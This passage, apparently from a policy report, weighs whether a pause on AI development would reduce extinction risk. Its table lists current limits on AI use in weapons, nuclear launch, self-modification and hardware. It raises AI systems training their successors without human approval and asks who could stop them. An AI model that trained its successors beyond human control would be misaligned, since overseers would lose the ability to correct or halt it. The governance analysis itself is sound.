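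Even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could justify a fairly long pause, but opponents can reasonably doubt that a pause would reduce the risk at all. A company that stopped alone might let a less careful one take the lead. The case for a pause also depends on what it covers. OpenAI's August pause affected certain training runs, and doctors and biologists could keep using existing models. A ban on AI systems training their successors without human approval would slow medical research less than a ban on all new models.

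| Power | Limits today | Who must follow them | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons in general | Laws of war; the experts' September text | States must obey the laws of war; the text binds nobody | Use outside war; how AI suggests targets; whether a treaty follows in 2028 |
| American autonomous weapons | Pentagon directive; Senate bill | The Pentagon must follow the directive, which it can change | Planning software; whether Congress passes the bill |
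| Nuclear launch | Biden and Xi's statement; national policies | Nobody by treaty | AI in warnings and advice; Russia |
| Self-modification and successors | Companies' thresholds and pauses; White House accord; reporting and risk rules in California and the EU | Companies, mostly by choice | Whether an AI system may train its successor, and who can stop it |
| Hardware | Export controls; machine safety and planning laws | Exporters, manufacturers and builders | Whether whole supply chains may run without people |
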